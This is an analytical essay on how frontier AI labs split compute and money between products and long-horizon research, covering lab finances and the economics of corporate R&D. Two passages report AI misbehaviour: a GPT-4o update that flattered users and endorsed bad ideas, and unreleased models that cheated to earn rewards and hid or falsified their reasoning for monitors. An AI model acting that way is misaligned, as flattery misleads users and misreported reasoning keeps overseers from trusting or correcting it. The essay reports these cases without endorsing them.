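OpenAI has narrowed its work further. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company announced the end of Sora in March 2026, and that Sora was using a lot of compute. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says the app was to close on 26 April and developers' access was to end on 24 September. OpenAI kept the research team and moved it to simulating the physical world, with robotics as the eventual use. Here the company gave up a product and kept research with a more distant payoff, though nobody outside the company knows how much compute the team still has.

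Other changes fit the staff's account better. By July OpenAI had downgraded or closed exploratory projects in video, hardware and AI for science, and at least 11 executives and project leaders had left since April, according to *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an overview by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. They included Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI also put safety and research under a single new vice-president. By August Greg Brockman was running the company day to day, according to a Verge article that Parekh cites.

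Pachocki has said that OpenAI's research priorities are increasingly separate from its short-term product strategy. In September he called for the whole industry to slow down, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). An industry-wide slowdown would ease the pressure that staff complained about, which a single lab can't easily do by slowing down alone.

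### Meta and Google

Meta broke more sharply with its earlier approach to research. Its research group, FAIR, had operated much like an academic laboratory since 2013, and its founder, Yann LeCun, doubted that language models could lead to human-level intelligence. In June 2025, after a disappointing release of its Llama 4 models, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

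In August, Wang divided the organisation into four parts: TBD Lab for the largest models, FAIR for longer-term research, and separate groups for products and applied research and for infrastructure. He told staff that FAIR would supply ideas for TBD Lab's training runs. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the other three groups and none from TBD Lab. Because the product group lost jobs too, the main beneficiary at Meta was TBD Lab, which was building the next frontier model. In November, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company. It is one of several labs whose founders wanted more distance from product pressure.

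In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the company's two main AI research teams, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Google had run DeepMind separately since buying it in 2014. Pichai wanted researchers who had been building rival models to share one programme and one supply of compute. A separate division, Google Research, continued to work on subjects such as algorithms, health and climate.

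Google has since moved product work closer to the lab. In late 2024 it transferred the team behind the Gemini app to Google DeepMind, and in June 2025 it gave the lab's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a second job as Google's chief AI architect, responsible for getting models into products faster. Google concentrated its language-model work while continuing the lab's research in biology, mathematics and weather forecasting, which is easier for a company with a very profitable search business and its own chips.

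By late 2025 Google had caught up with OpenAI. Tworek credits Google with good decisions but mostly blames OpenAI, which he says moved too slowly and wasted its lead. The merger may have helped, but Google's money and chips would probably have made it a strong competitor anyway.

### Concentrate or explore?

Pachocki makes the main argument for concentrating compute. Many projects could use a little more, and each small transfer would look efficient on its own, but together they would leave too little for the large experiments that matter most. OpenAI therefore sets aside a large block of compute for the methods it thinks will scale best, and leaves some easy improvements undone.

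Pachocki said research leaders normally try not to worry too much about a model's immediate quality, but he sees a research reason to care about it. OpenAI's models now do some of the research, so he expects the quality of today's model to help determine how fast later work goes. If he is right, some near-term work also speeds up long-horizon research.

A former employee told the Financial Times that labs compete to have the best model every quarter, which pushes them towards what they already know how to do. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, thinks this race matters less than it seems, because users' habits now protect OpenAI more than its research lead does. If she is right, OpenAI could safely do more exploratory research, though its managers might equally conclude that the company needs less research.

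Supporters of exploration can point to reasoning models. Chen recalls that when OpenAI began this work, its existing training methods were so successful that colleagues asked why it should invest in anything else. The work needed the conviction of a few leaders, including Pachocki and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to win the company's support. It led to o1, released in 2024, and rivals soon built reasoning models of their own. However, this is a single success, and OpenAI has not published a list of its failed bets from the same period. Reasoning models also built on language models, so they are better evidence for exploration close to a lab's main research than for a search for a new architecture.

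Tworek argues that the large labs have become too alike. They all refine the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and sell products that most users can't tell apart. He blames the race for the best model, rigid teams that make joint projects difficult, and salaries so high that researchers avoid risks that might cost them their jobs. If the Transformer has a serious limit, all of these labs will reach it together, and a lab with an alternative would have a large advantage. But Tworek admires Anthropic for its focus, which let it do well with less compute and fewer people, so he doesn't consider focus a mistake in itself.

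A simple calculation shows what a protected share would cost the main line. If a lab's compute grows by a factor *g* each year and it reserves a share *s* for exploration, the main line reaches any given level of compute later by:

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

If Anthropic's computing capacity grew fourfold a year, as its compute spending has, reserving 10% for exploration would delay the main line by about four weeks, and reserving 20% would delay it by about eight. At OpenAI's threefold growth, a 10% reserve would mean a delay of about five weeks. The delay stays the same if the lab keeps reserving the same share, unless falling behind reduces its revenue or slows its research. This estimate leaves out any benefit of exploration to the main line, so it probably overstates the delay over a long period.

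Delaying a release by four weeks is a small sacrifice for a project that might take ten years, but it is a third of the time available to a lab trying to have the best model every quarter. The case for a reserve depends on how much a lab loses by releasing a model a month late, which it can estimate from its own sales, and on how often exploratory projects succeed, which is much harder to know.

A reserve also needs precise terms. OpenAI promised Superalignment 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, but one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how much it would get each year. The executives who ran the rest of research could refuse the team's requests, and all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20%.

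## Do products support research, and can a lab do without them?

A lab with no products would not have customers competing with its researchers for chips, but it would lose the revenue, what it learns about its models from customers' use, and the benefit of using its own commercial tools in-house. Anthropic's sales now cover roughly all its spending, including research, while OpenAI's fell far short in 2025. Several newer labs have raised a billion dollars or more with no product to sell. That is enough for a serious attempt at one or two ideas, but it pays for only a fraction of the experiments a frontier lab can run.

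### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that each model earns back the cost of developing it. On this view, their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) checked the claim for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI does not report revenue by model, so they used figures for all its products over those four months. They published the analysis in January and raised their estimate of inference costs in a March revision.

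OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. At an average of about $1.5 billion a month, four months of revenue comes to about $6 billion. To estimate the cost of inference compute, Sevilla and colleagues started from a reported gross margin of 33% for the whole year, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion running its models. They assigned a share of that cost to GPT-5's months in proportion to revenue.

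| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference compute | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | About $2 billion |
| Staff who run and support the products | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Profit before research | About zero |
| R&D in the four months before release | $5 billion |

Gross profit covered about 40% of the research cost. Even at a gross margin of 45%, the top of the estimated range, gross profit would have been $2.7 billion, still less than the research cost. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under a separate agreement, which turned a break-even result before research costs into a loss.

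At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn back $5 billion. It had four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Sevilla and colleagues compare a frontier model to equipment that loses value very quickly. Free users also reduced the profit, since 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference compute went to people who paid nothing. Without them, gross profit would have been between $3.5 billion and $4 billion, still less than $5 billion. OpenAI would also have lost the people who start on the free version and later pay.

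The answer depends heavily on how much research is counted as part of GPT-5's cost. The $5 billion is everything OpenAI spent on R&D between the release of its previous reasoning model, o3, in April and the release of GPT-5 in August. It leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 relied on, and it includes failed experiments and work meant for later models. If final training runs took a tenth of research compute, as they did in 2024, they cost roughly $270 million over the four months, and GPT-5 earned that back about seven times over. GPT-5 breaks even if 40% of the R&D was for it and the rest was for later models. Altman and Amodei could therefore be right under a narrow definition of a model's cost. But OpenAI still has to fund the rest of its research, and what its customers paid in 2025 did not cover it.

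OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 suggest that its finances were somewhat worse than Sevilla and colleagues estimated. The accounts show an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to capefearadvisors, while Sevilla and colleagues put R&D for the year at $15 billion. Microsoft's share of revenue would explain about $2.6 billion of the difference. That leaves more than $3 billion that OpenAI spent on either research or running the business, beyond what their analysis assumed.

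### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Sales that quarter paid for everything the company did, including research on unreleased models. That is a harder test than the one GPT-5 failed, because each new generation of research usually costs more than the last.

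The small operating loss in the third quarter does little to change this. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) reports that, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic made a profit of $2.46 billion, up from $2.24 billion. The margin on that measure fell from 19% to 15%.

Anthropic also passes a rough version of the GPT-5 test. If a third of its $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter went to serving customers, which is about the highest share consistent with Downing's estimate for the first half, its gross profit on $17.0 billion of revenue would be $13.7 billion. That is more than it spent on research in the previous quarter, which must have been less than its total operating expense of $10.6 billion, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Serving customers would have to account for nearly two-thirds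 of the compute bill to reverse the result.

The main difference from OpenAI is the gross margin, about 80% on these assumptions, compared with 30% for GPT-5. Rapid growth also helps, because each quarter's sales are compared with research from a quarter when the company was smaller, but that advantage is shrinking. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts took away about $600 million between the two quarters, as Nolan notes.

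The revenue also depends on a constant supply of new models, which requires a great deal of near-term research. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A lab that diverted too much of its research from the next release could, within two or three releases, lose the income that pays for long-horizon work.

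OpenAI publishes no quarterly accounts. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) had passed $25 billion by February 2026, up from about $20 billion at the end of 2025. Sales growth alone is weak evidence that the company now covers its research costs, because spending on inference and research may have grown just as fast.

### Borrowing against future sales

Labs can raise money on the prospect of product sales before customers have paid. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing for that plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

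About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, would cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed part. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres, and Google partly guarantees the rent. The lenders were relying on Anthropic's future sales, but a richer company had at least partly guaranteed most of the debt.

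Anthropic had raised $141 billion by selling shares and still had $131 billion when it filed its prospectus, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Customers have therefore paid for most of its research so far, and the investors' cash serves largely as a reserve that makes suppliers and lenders willing to sign long contracts.

Those contracts commit Anthropic to spending $895 billion over roughly two decades, as Rijo reports, and Williams calculates that the company's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. If growth stalled, Anthropic would still owe the payments. It could use the chips for research, but it would need paying customers for a large part of them, and exploratory projects with no foreseeable revenue would be easy to cut. Some of the suppliers are also rivals, including SpaceX, which rents Anthropic more than 220,000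 chips for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026).

Shareholders could also press for quicker returns. Anthropic's founders have limited that risk by giving themselves 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can appoint most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The company's legal form also requires it to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. These rules let the founders protect long-horizon research but do not require them to.

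### What customers reveal

Millions of people put a model to uses that no testing team would think of. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The update had done well in automated tests and small user trials, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later said that none of its pre-release tests had measured flattery directly, and it began to build some that did.

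In the same episode, OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this signal had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. People often reward a pleasant answer over a correct one, so a lab that learns from its customers can end up training models to please them, and then has to spend researchers' time repairing the damage.

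Sales are cruder evidence. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models, limits that came with its Fable model's data-retention rules, and a strong competing model from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that people use AI less in the summer. A researcher can't tell from the revenue figures which of these mattered, or what to change.

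Customer use also reveals some needs better than others. Programmers quickly notice when a model breaks their code, so a lab gets plenty of evidence about coding. But customers cannot ask for a learning method that nobody has invented, and they have no reason to report a weakness that will only matter in much more capable systems. Their complaints therefore direct research towards current models, which helps a lab improve those models but does little to help it find a replacement.

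### When researchers use the product

Labs sell coding assistants to other companies and give the same tools to their own staff. Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude, and its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024, according to PitchBook. Volume of code is a weak measure of research, since a tool that writes code quickly may write more than anyone needs. Measuring how much these tools speed up the research itself is a separate and harder problem.

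Selling a tool improves it for internal use. Customers pay for much of its development, and their work exposes faults that researchers would otherwise have to find themselves. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, presents "closing the loop", or using AI to speed up AI research, as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

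Internal use takes up compute that the company could have sold, though a single research task can be cheap. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. That would cost about $1,250 at the highest current list price, $40 per million tokens, and is about ten times the usage someone on a $200-a-month plan could get in the same time. The model was unreleased and may have been more expensive to run. At the price of Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, the run would have cost about $3,900.

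At these prices, a lab with no products can buy this benefit from a competitor. A small team with a billion dollars can afford thousands of these runs, and its researchers can use the same coding assistants as everyone else. But the lab can only buy access to models that their makers choose to release, and the makers can change the terms.

### Labs that put research first

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said it would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing until it was finished. SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. It does much of its research on Google's chips. It had released no model by November 2025. Gross, its first chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025 after Meta had tried to buy the company, and Sutskever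 took over.

Thinking Machines Lab found customers sooner. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 and raised $2 billion within five months. In October it released Tinker, a service for adapting open models to particular tasks, and it has also published research on training methods. The early product did not stop staff from leaving: co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta that month, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. In March 2026 the company announced a plan to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips from 2027, with Nvidia also investing in it. Anthropic's lease of slightly more than a gigawatt of chips needed $34.5 billion of debt. A lab that raised $2 billion in its first round can't reach that scale without large sales or a supplier willing to take on much of the risk.

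Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised just over $1 billion in March 2026. It develops world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change rather than the next piece of text. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said at the time that the company was starting with fundamental research and that commercial uses could take years. LeCun now has the independence from language-model products that he lacked in his last months at Meta, but much less money than Meta could have given him.

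Two labs that emerged in early 2026 are pursuing other methods. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience, and sought about $1 billion. Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders, set out to raise between $500 million and $1 billion for Core Automation, which works on continual learning. Investors are willing to fund long-horizon research without a product, at least when a famous researcher is in charge. It is too early to judge from the labs' output whether the money was well spent.

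Sutskever has argued that labs without products have less of a disadvantage in compute than it seems. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that much of the money raised by the large companies goes to inference. A company with a product also needs engineers and salespeople, its researchers spend time on product features, and it divides what remains among many lines of work. He added that major ideas had begun with modest experiments, and that researchers had trained AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, on two chips and developed the Transformer on no more than 64.

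Published figures partly support this. OpenAI spent about half its compute budget on inference in 2025, which left about $8 billion for research. If SSI spends its $3 billion over three years and puts 80% of it into compute, it will have $800 million a year, about a tenth as much. OpenAI's compute spending on long-horizon research alone would fall to SSI's level only if preparing each release cost more than eight times as much as the final training run, a ratio that is possible but high.

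Sutskever's argument is stronger for a single idea than for a whole company. If OpenAI divided most of its research compute among 15 large bets, as in the earlier illustration, each would get $427 million on average. SSI could put nearly twice as much behind one idea, but it would have far fewer ideas to fall back on if that one failed.

Supporters of large labs reply that a small experiment cannot show whether an idea works at scale. The tests of SmolLM3 showed that a change which helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The final run for GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million, so one failed test of that size would use up half of SSI's compute for the year. The history of the Transformer fits both this reply and Sutskever's argument. Google's researchers developed it cheaply, but only much larger training runs, many of them at OpenAI, showed how much it could do. Sutskever accepts that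 more compute helps a lab build the very best system, but he claims that a lab doesn't need the most compute to discover how.

The gap is also growing. SSI's $3 billion would have paid for about four weeks of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. A research-first lab can raise more, but to keep pace it would need to raise as much from investors every year as Anthropic now gets from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as research organisations without products and started selling access to models as their compute bills grew. Azhar now writes that Anthropic "is no longer a lab". Thinking Machines moved in the same direction within eight months. Sutskever told Patel that SSI's plan might change too, because the research could take longer than expected and he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI.

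### Keeping the strongest models inside

A large lab could also separate research from products by selling some models and keeping the best for its own use. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards against the model's hacking abilities, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its risk policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has since released Astra.

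Anthropic's "Model 2" is closer to a pure research tool. The company said in August that it had no plans to release the model, which appeared to be more powerful than its best product. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains but doesn't intend to sell. Staff were using it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model can still earn money indirectly if it produces code or training data for the models that customers use.

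By November some employees wanted to make this the rule. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both had unreleased models far more powerful than their products, and researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Models trained by trial and error had become better at cheating to earn rewards. Some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether the problems were fixable, whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public, and whether to train new ones at all.

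Keeping a model internal limits how many people can misuse it or steal access to it, but doesn't help if its own developers can't control it. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of another company, Hugging Face.

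The lab would also lose evidence about its best models. Anthropic was already less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. With no outside customers, it would depend on its own employees to notice what the tests missed, and they use models for a narrower range of work than customers do.

The effect on research funding would depend on what competitors did. If only one lab held back, its products would fall behind, and Anthropic's reliance on models less than six months old suggests that its revenue could suffer quickly. If every leading lab held back, customers would have nothing better to switch to. Some people see a solution in offering limited access through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. An internal model could also help produce valuable results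 without going on sale.

Withholding models could slow the spread of AI without slowing its development. One analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably be the first to build AI that matches people at most tasks if its competitors slowed down and it continued its internal work. Parekh is more hopeful, suggesting that the labs' own fears may be the next best way to slow AI if governments do not act. The effect depends on whether the labs stop training stronger models or only stop selling them. If they only stop selling them, chips that would have served customers could go to research, and smaller labs that rent the leaders' tools would fall further behind.

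## Why would a company pay for research that its rivals can use?

Even a lab with enough revenue to fund long-horizon research has a reason to limit it, because competitors can often use a successful result without paying for the research. Economists have argued since 1959 that companies do too little research for this reason, and that the shortfall is worst for basic research. Companies still do some because a head start can recover a project's cost even if competitors later learn the result, and because they need their own researchers to understand what others discover. Both motives are strong at frontier labs, but they favour work that brings returns within a few product cycles over work that might take ten years.

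### Why companies fund too little research

In a 1959 article, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, the economist Richard Nelson argued that a project is worthwhile for society if its total benefits exceed its cost, but a company will pay for it only if the company's own share of the benefits does. The gap between the total benefits and the company's share is widest for basic research, because its results are unpredictable and often useful in industries where the company sells nothing. Nelson therefore expected most corporate basic research to come from companies with many product lines. He also inferred from the fact that companies do any basic research that society would probably gain from more of it. A company presumably stops at the project whose benefit to the company only just covers the cost, and that project's benefit to society is still greater than its cost.

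Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, traced the problem to the nature of the information that research produces. Nobody will fully insure a research project against failure, because the insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed. Using a discovery tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know to other firms. Once a discovery exists, letting another person use it costs almost nothing, so charging for it excludes people who would have benefited. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. AI labs partly avoid this difficulty by selling access to a model, which lets customers pay for what a method produces without learning the method.

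Arrow thought basic research would suffer most, because its results are used mainly in other research. If tests show that a certain metal resists heat, a patent holder might be able to charge users of the metal, but could hardly charge every researcher who then decides to test related metals. Scaling tests are a close parallel in AI. Every lab that extrapolates from small models to large ones benefits from the relation that Kaplan and colleagues published, and Hoffmann and colleagues benefited from it in their later work.

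If a project costs 100 and creates 300 of value, a lab that captures 30% of that value receives 90 and loses 10. The lab therefore does not go ahead, and society misses a net gain of 200. The lab would have to capture a third of the value to break even. The table shows what happens when one condition changes.

| Case | Total value | Lab receives | Lab's profit | Society's net gain if the project goes ahead |
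|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | 90 | −10 | 200 |
| Six-month head start | 300 | 115 | 15 | 200 |
| Secrecy | 240 | 108 | 8 | 140 |
| Complementary assets | 300 | 120 | 20 | 200 |
| Complementary assets, but the value arrives five years later | 149 | 60 | −40 | 49 |

In the head-start case, the research produces value evenly over three years, and the lab captures 80% of it until rivals catch up and 30% afterwards. The lab needs a lead of about ten weeks to break even. Secrecy raises the lab's share to 45% but reduces the total value by a fifth, because outsiders cannot build on the result. It leaves society worse off than if the lab had published, but better off than if the lab had never done the research.

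Complementary assets are the other things a company needs to make money from a discovery, such as factories, chips or an established customer base. In the table they raise the lab's share to 40%. Xerox had the right assets for only some of its discoveries. Its Palo Alto research centre, PARC, was among the most inventive corporate laboratories of the 1970s, and Apple, Microsoft and 3Com built businesses on its ideas. The laser printer was close to Xerox's copier business, and inventions like it earned back what the company had spent on PARC, at least for a time.

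The last row discounts future income at 15% a year, and shows why a distant payoff is such an obstacle. With total value *V*, cost *C*, discount rate *d* and a wait of *t* years, the lab must capture at least this share:

required share = *C* × (1 + *d*)^*t* ÷ *V*

In the example, the required share is 33% with no wait, 51% with a three-year wait and 67% with a five-year wait. With an eight-year wait it passes 100%, so the project would lose money even if nothing leaked. Better protection from rivals would therefore not make some long-horizon projects profitable, because they are too slow.

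Risk adds to the problem. A project with a 10% chance of creating 3,000 also has an expected value of 300, but a company that can afford only one such project will probably get nothing. A company with 20 such projects, all independent, has an 88% chance of at least one success. Arrow concluded that a large corporation with many small projects can insure itself, though imperfectly. OpenAI, with its list of about 300 projects, is better placed to do this than Safe Superintelligence.

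Nelson later came to think that such calculations assume too much. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (Nelson, 2006), he still agreed with most of his old article but wrote that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly. Researchers often fail to imagine what will happen, so they can't give it a probability. If he is right, a lab can't reliably rank exploratory projects by expected return, and a field needs many groups trying different approaches. That is a reason to worry when several labs concentrate on the same architecture, however much they spend in total.

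### What a company gains besides the result

In 1990 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked why companies do basic research with their own money. According to AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a reader's summary of his article, companies sometimes make basic discoveries by accident while trying to solve a practical problem, and a few of these discoveries have won Nobel Prizes. Nelson gives an example from Bell Laboratories, where William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realised that the existing theory was incomplete, and his work on a better one contributed to his Nobel Prize.

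Rosenberg also noted that scientists have goals of their own, which can lead them to do basic research inside applied projects. Established firms can wait longer for a return. In unusual markets, such as those where a government is the main buyer, basic research can persuade customers that a company is competent. His most influential point is that a company may have to take part in a research community to stay in touch with it.

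Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already built a model on a similar idea, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, developed further. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, understand it and put it to commercial use. It depends mostly on what the firm already knows, so research has two products: new results, and a greater ability to learn from everyone else. In simplified form:

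usable knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × (rivals' leaked research + research from universities and other outsiders)

A firm's own research can bring in direct returns, and it also raises the firm's absorptive capacity. Suppose the project in the earlier example brings the lab 90 directly, and outside research would be worth 400 to the lab if it could use all of it. If the project raises the share the lab can use from 20% to 25%, it brings in another 20. The total is 110, so the lab goes ahead. If the outside research were worth only 100, the extra gain would be 5, for a total of 95, and the lab would not go ahead.

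Leaks can therefore encourage research as well as discourage it. A lab loses when rivals learn from its work, but the more its rivals' work leaks, the more the lab gains from having people who can understand that work. Cohen and Levinthal expected this gain to be greatest where outside knowledge is hard to absorb because it is complex or poorly documented, later findings depend on earlier ones, the field moves fast, or the research was not designed for the firm's needs. If anyone could use a rival's results without expertise, doing its own research would not help a firm learn from others.

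Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, using research spending as a percentage of sales from 1975 to 1977. A separate survey had asked research managers which sciences mattered in their industry and how well firms could protect their inventions. When a basic science was rated one point more relevant on the seven-point scale, research spending as a share of sales tended to be 0.19 percentage points higher. An extra point for an applied science, which is usually easier for a company to use, went with spending 0.08 percentage points lower. Computer science was the only applied science with an effect like that of a basic science, and Cohen and Levinthal suggested this was because it was progressing rapidly.

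Within the chemical and electrical equipment sectors, firms did more research in industries where inventions were harder to protect. Under the classic argument, they should have done less. But the study compared industries at a single point in time, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The link was also weaker under one of the statistical methods. The study is better evidence that absorptive capacity matters than that leaks increase research overall.

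Absorptive capacity also helps to explain why a lab might keep a small team on a method it doubts. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a firm that has invested nothing in a field may not notice an important advance there, or realise that it should have invested. A few researchers working on alternatives to the Transformer could help a lab respond quickly if another company made one work, even if their own project had failed. This argument supports a smaller effort than a serious attempt to make an alternative work first.

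### Paying people to try things that may fail

A company that wants exploratory research still has to persuade its employees to do it. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) analyses this as a choice between a familiar method with a known chance of success and a new one whose quality people can learn only by trying it. The new method is less likely to work the first time, but a success shows that it is worth repeating, and after a failure the employee can return to the familiar method.

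In an example with two rounds of work, a familiar method succeeds half the time, so using it in both rounds yields one success on average. A new method has a 35% chance of always working and a 65% chance of never working. An employee who tries the new method first, and returns to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 successes, which is slightly better for the company. But if the company dismisses anyone who fails in the first round, the employee can expect 0.70 successes with the new method and 0.75 with the familiar one. An employee paid for each success will then choose the familiar method.

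Manso shows that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for long-term success. The employee also needs job security and a credible promise that the company will not change the terms. Ordinary pay for performance punishes early failure whatever the cause. Tolerating failure can also protect people who make no effort, which is why the large reward has to come later.

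In Manso's model, exploration requires timely feedback, so OpenAI's project reviews every month or two don't threaten it unless a weak early result makes a team lose its chips or a researcher lose a very large salary. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team compute over four years but set no schedule that would have made the promise credible. A lab could get closer to Manso's contract by fixing a project's compute for two years and using the reviews during that time to improve the work.

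### How much of the benefit goes to others?

One firm's research can help another firm by giving it ideas, or hurt it by taking its customers. Economists have to separate these two effects to find out whether companies do too little research. If the second effect dominated, companies might be doing too much. For example, a project that costs 100 could create 50 of new value, of which the lab captures 15, and also take 90 of profit from competitors. The lab would gain 5, but society would lose 50.

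*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) distinguishes two effects of another firm's research: the knowledge a firm gains and the sales it loses. It measures how close firms are in technology, by the fields they patent in, and in the market, by the industries they sell in. IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola, for example, were all close in technology, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola in semiconductors. Since Intel and IBM didn't compete, any benefit to IBM from Intel's research would not be hidden by sales lost to Intel.

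The basic measure of closeness compares the share of each firm's patents in every technology class *k*:

closeness of A and B = Σ(a_k × b_k) ÷ √(Σa_k² × Σb_k²)

Closeness is 1 if the two firms spread their patents in the same way and 0 if they have no class in common. If A splits its patents equally between two classes and all of B's are in one of them, it is 0.71. For each firm, the economists added up the research of all other firms, weighted by closeness. To measure exposure to competitors' research, they did the same using closeness in sales instead of patents. They then looked at outcomes including patents, productivity and market value. Ideas from other firms should raise all three, while competitors' research should reduce a firm's market value without directly affecting what it knows.

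A new scientific opportunity could raise research and productivity at many firms at once, which would look like a spillover. To separate the two, the study used changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. When a state makes its credit more generous, firms with laboratories there do more research for a reason unrelated to new ideas, so any later change at firms with similar technology is more likely to be caused by that research. The method would still mislead if states tended to change their credits when local industries were booming for other reasons.

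Bloom and colleagues found that firms gained much more from each other's ideas than they lost to competition, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. An earlier draft, *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2010), estimated the return at 38% for society and 20% for the firm, and the best level of research for society at two to three times the actual level. Research by small firms returned less to society because they tended to work in niches where few others could use their results.

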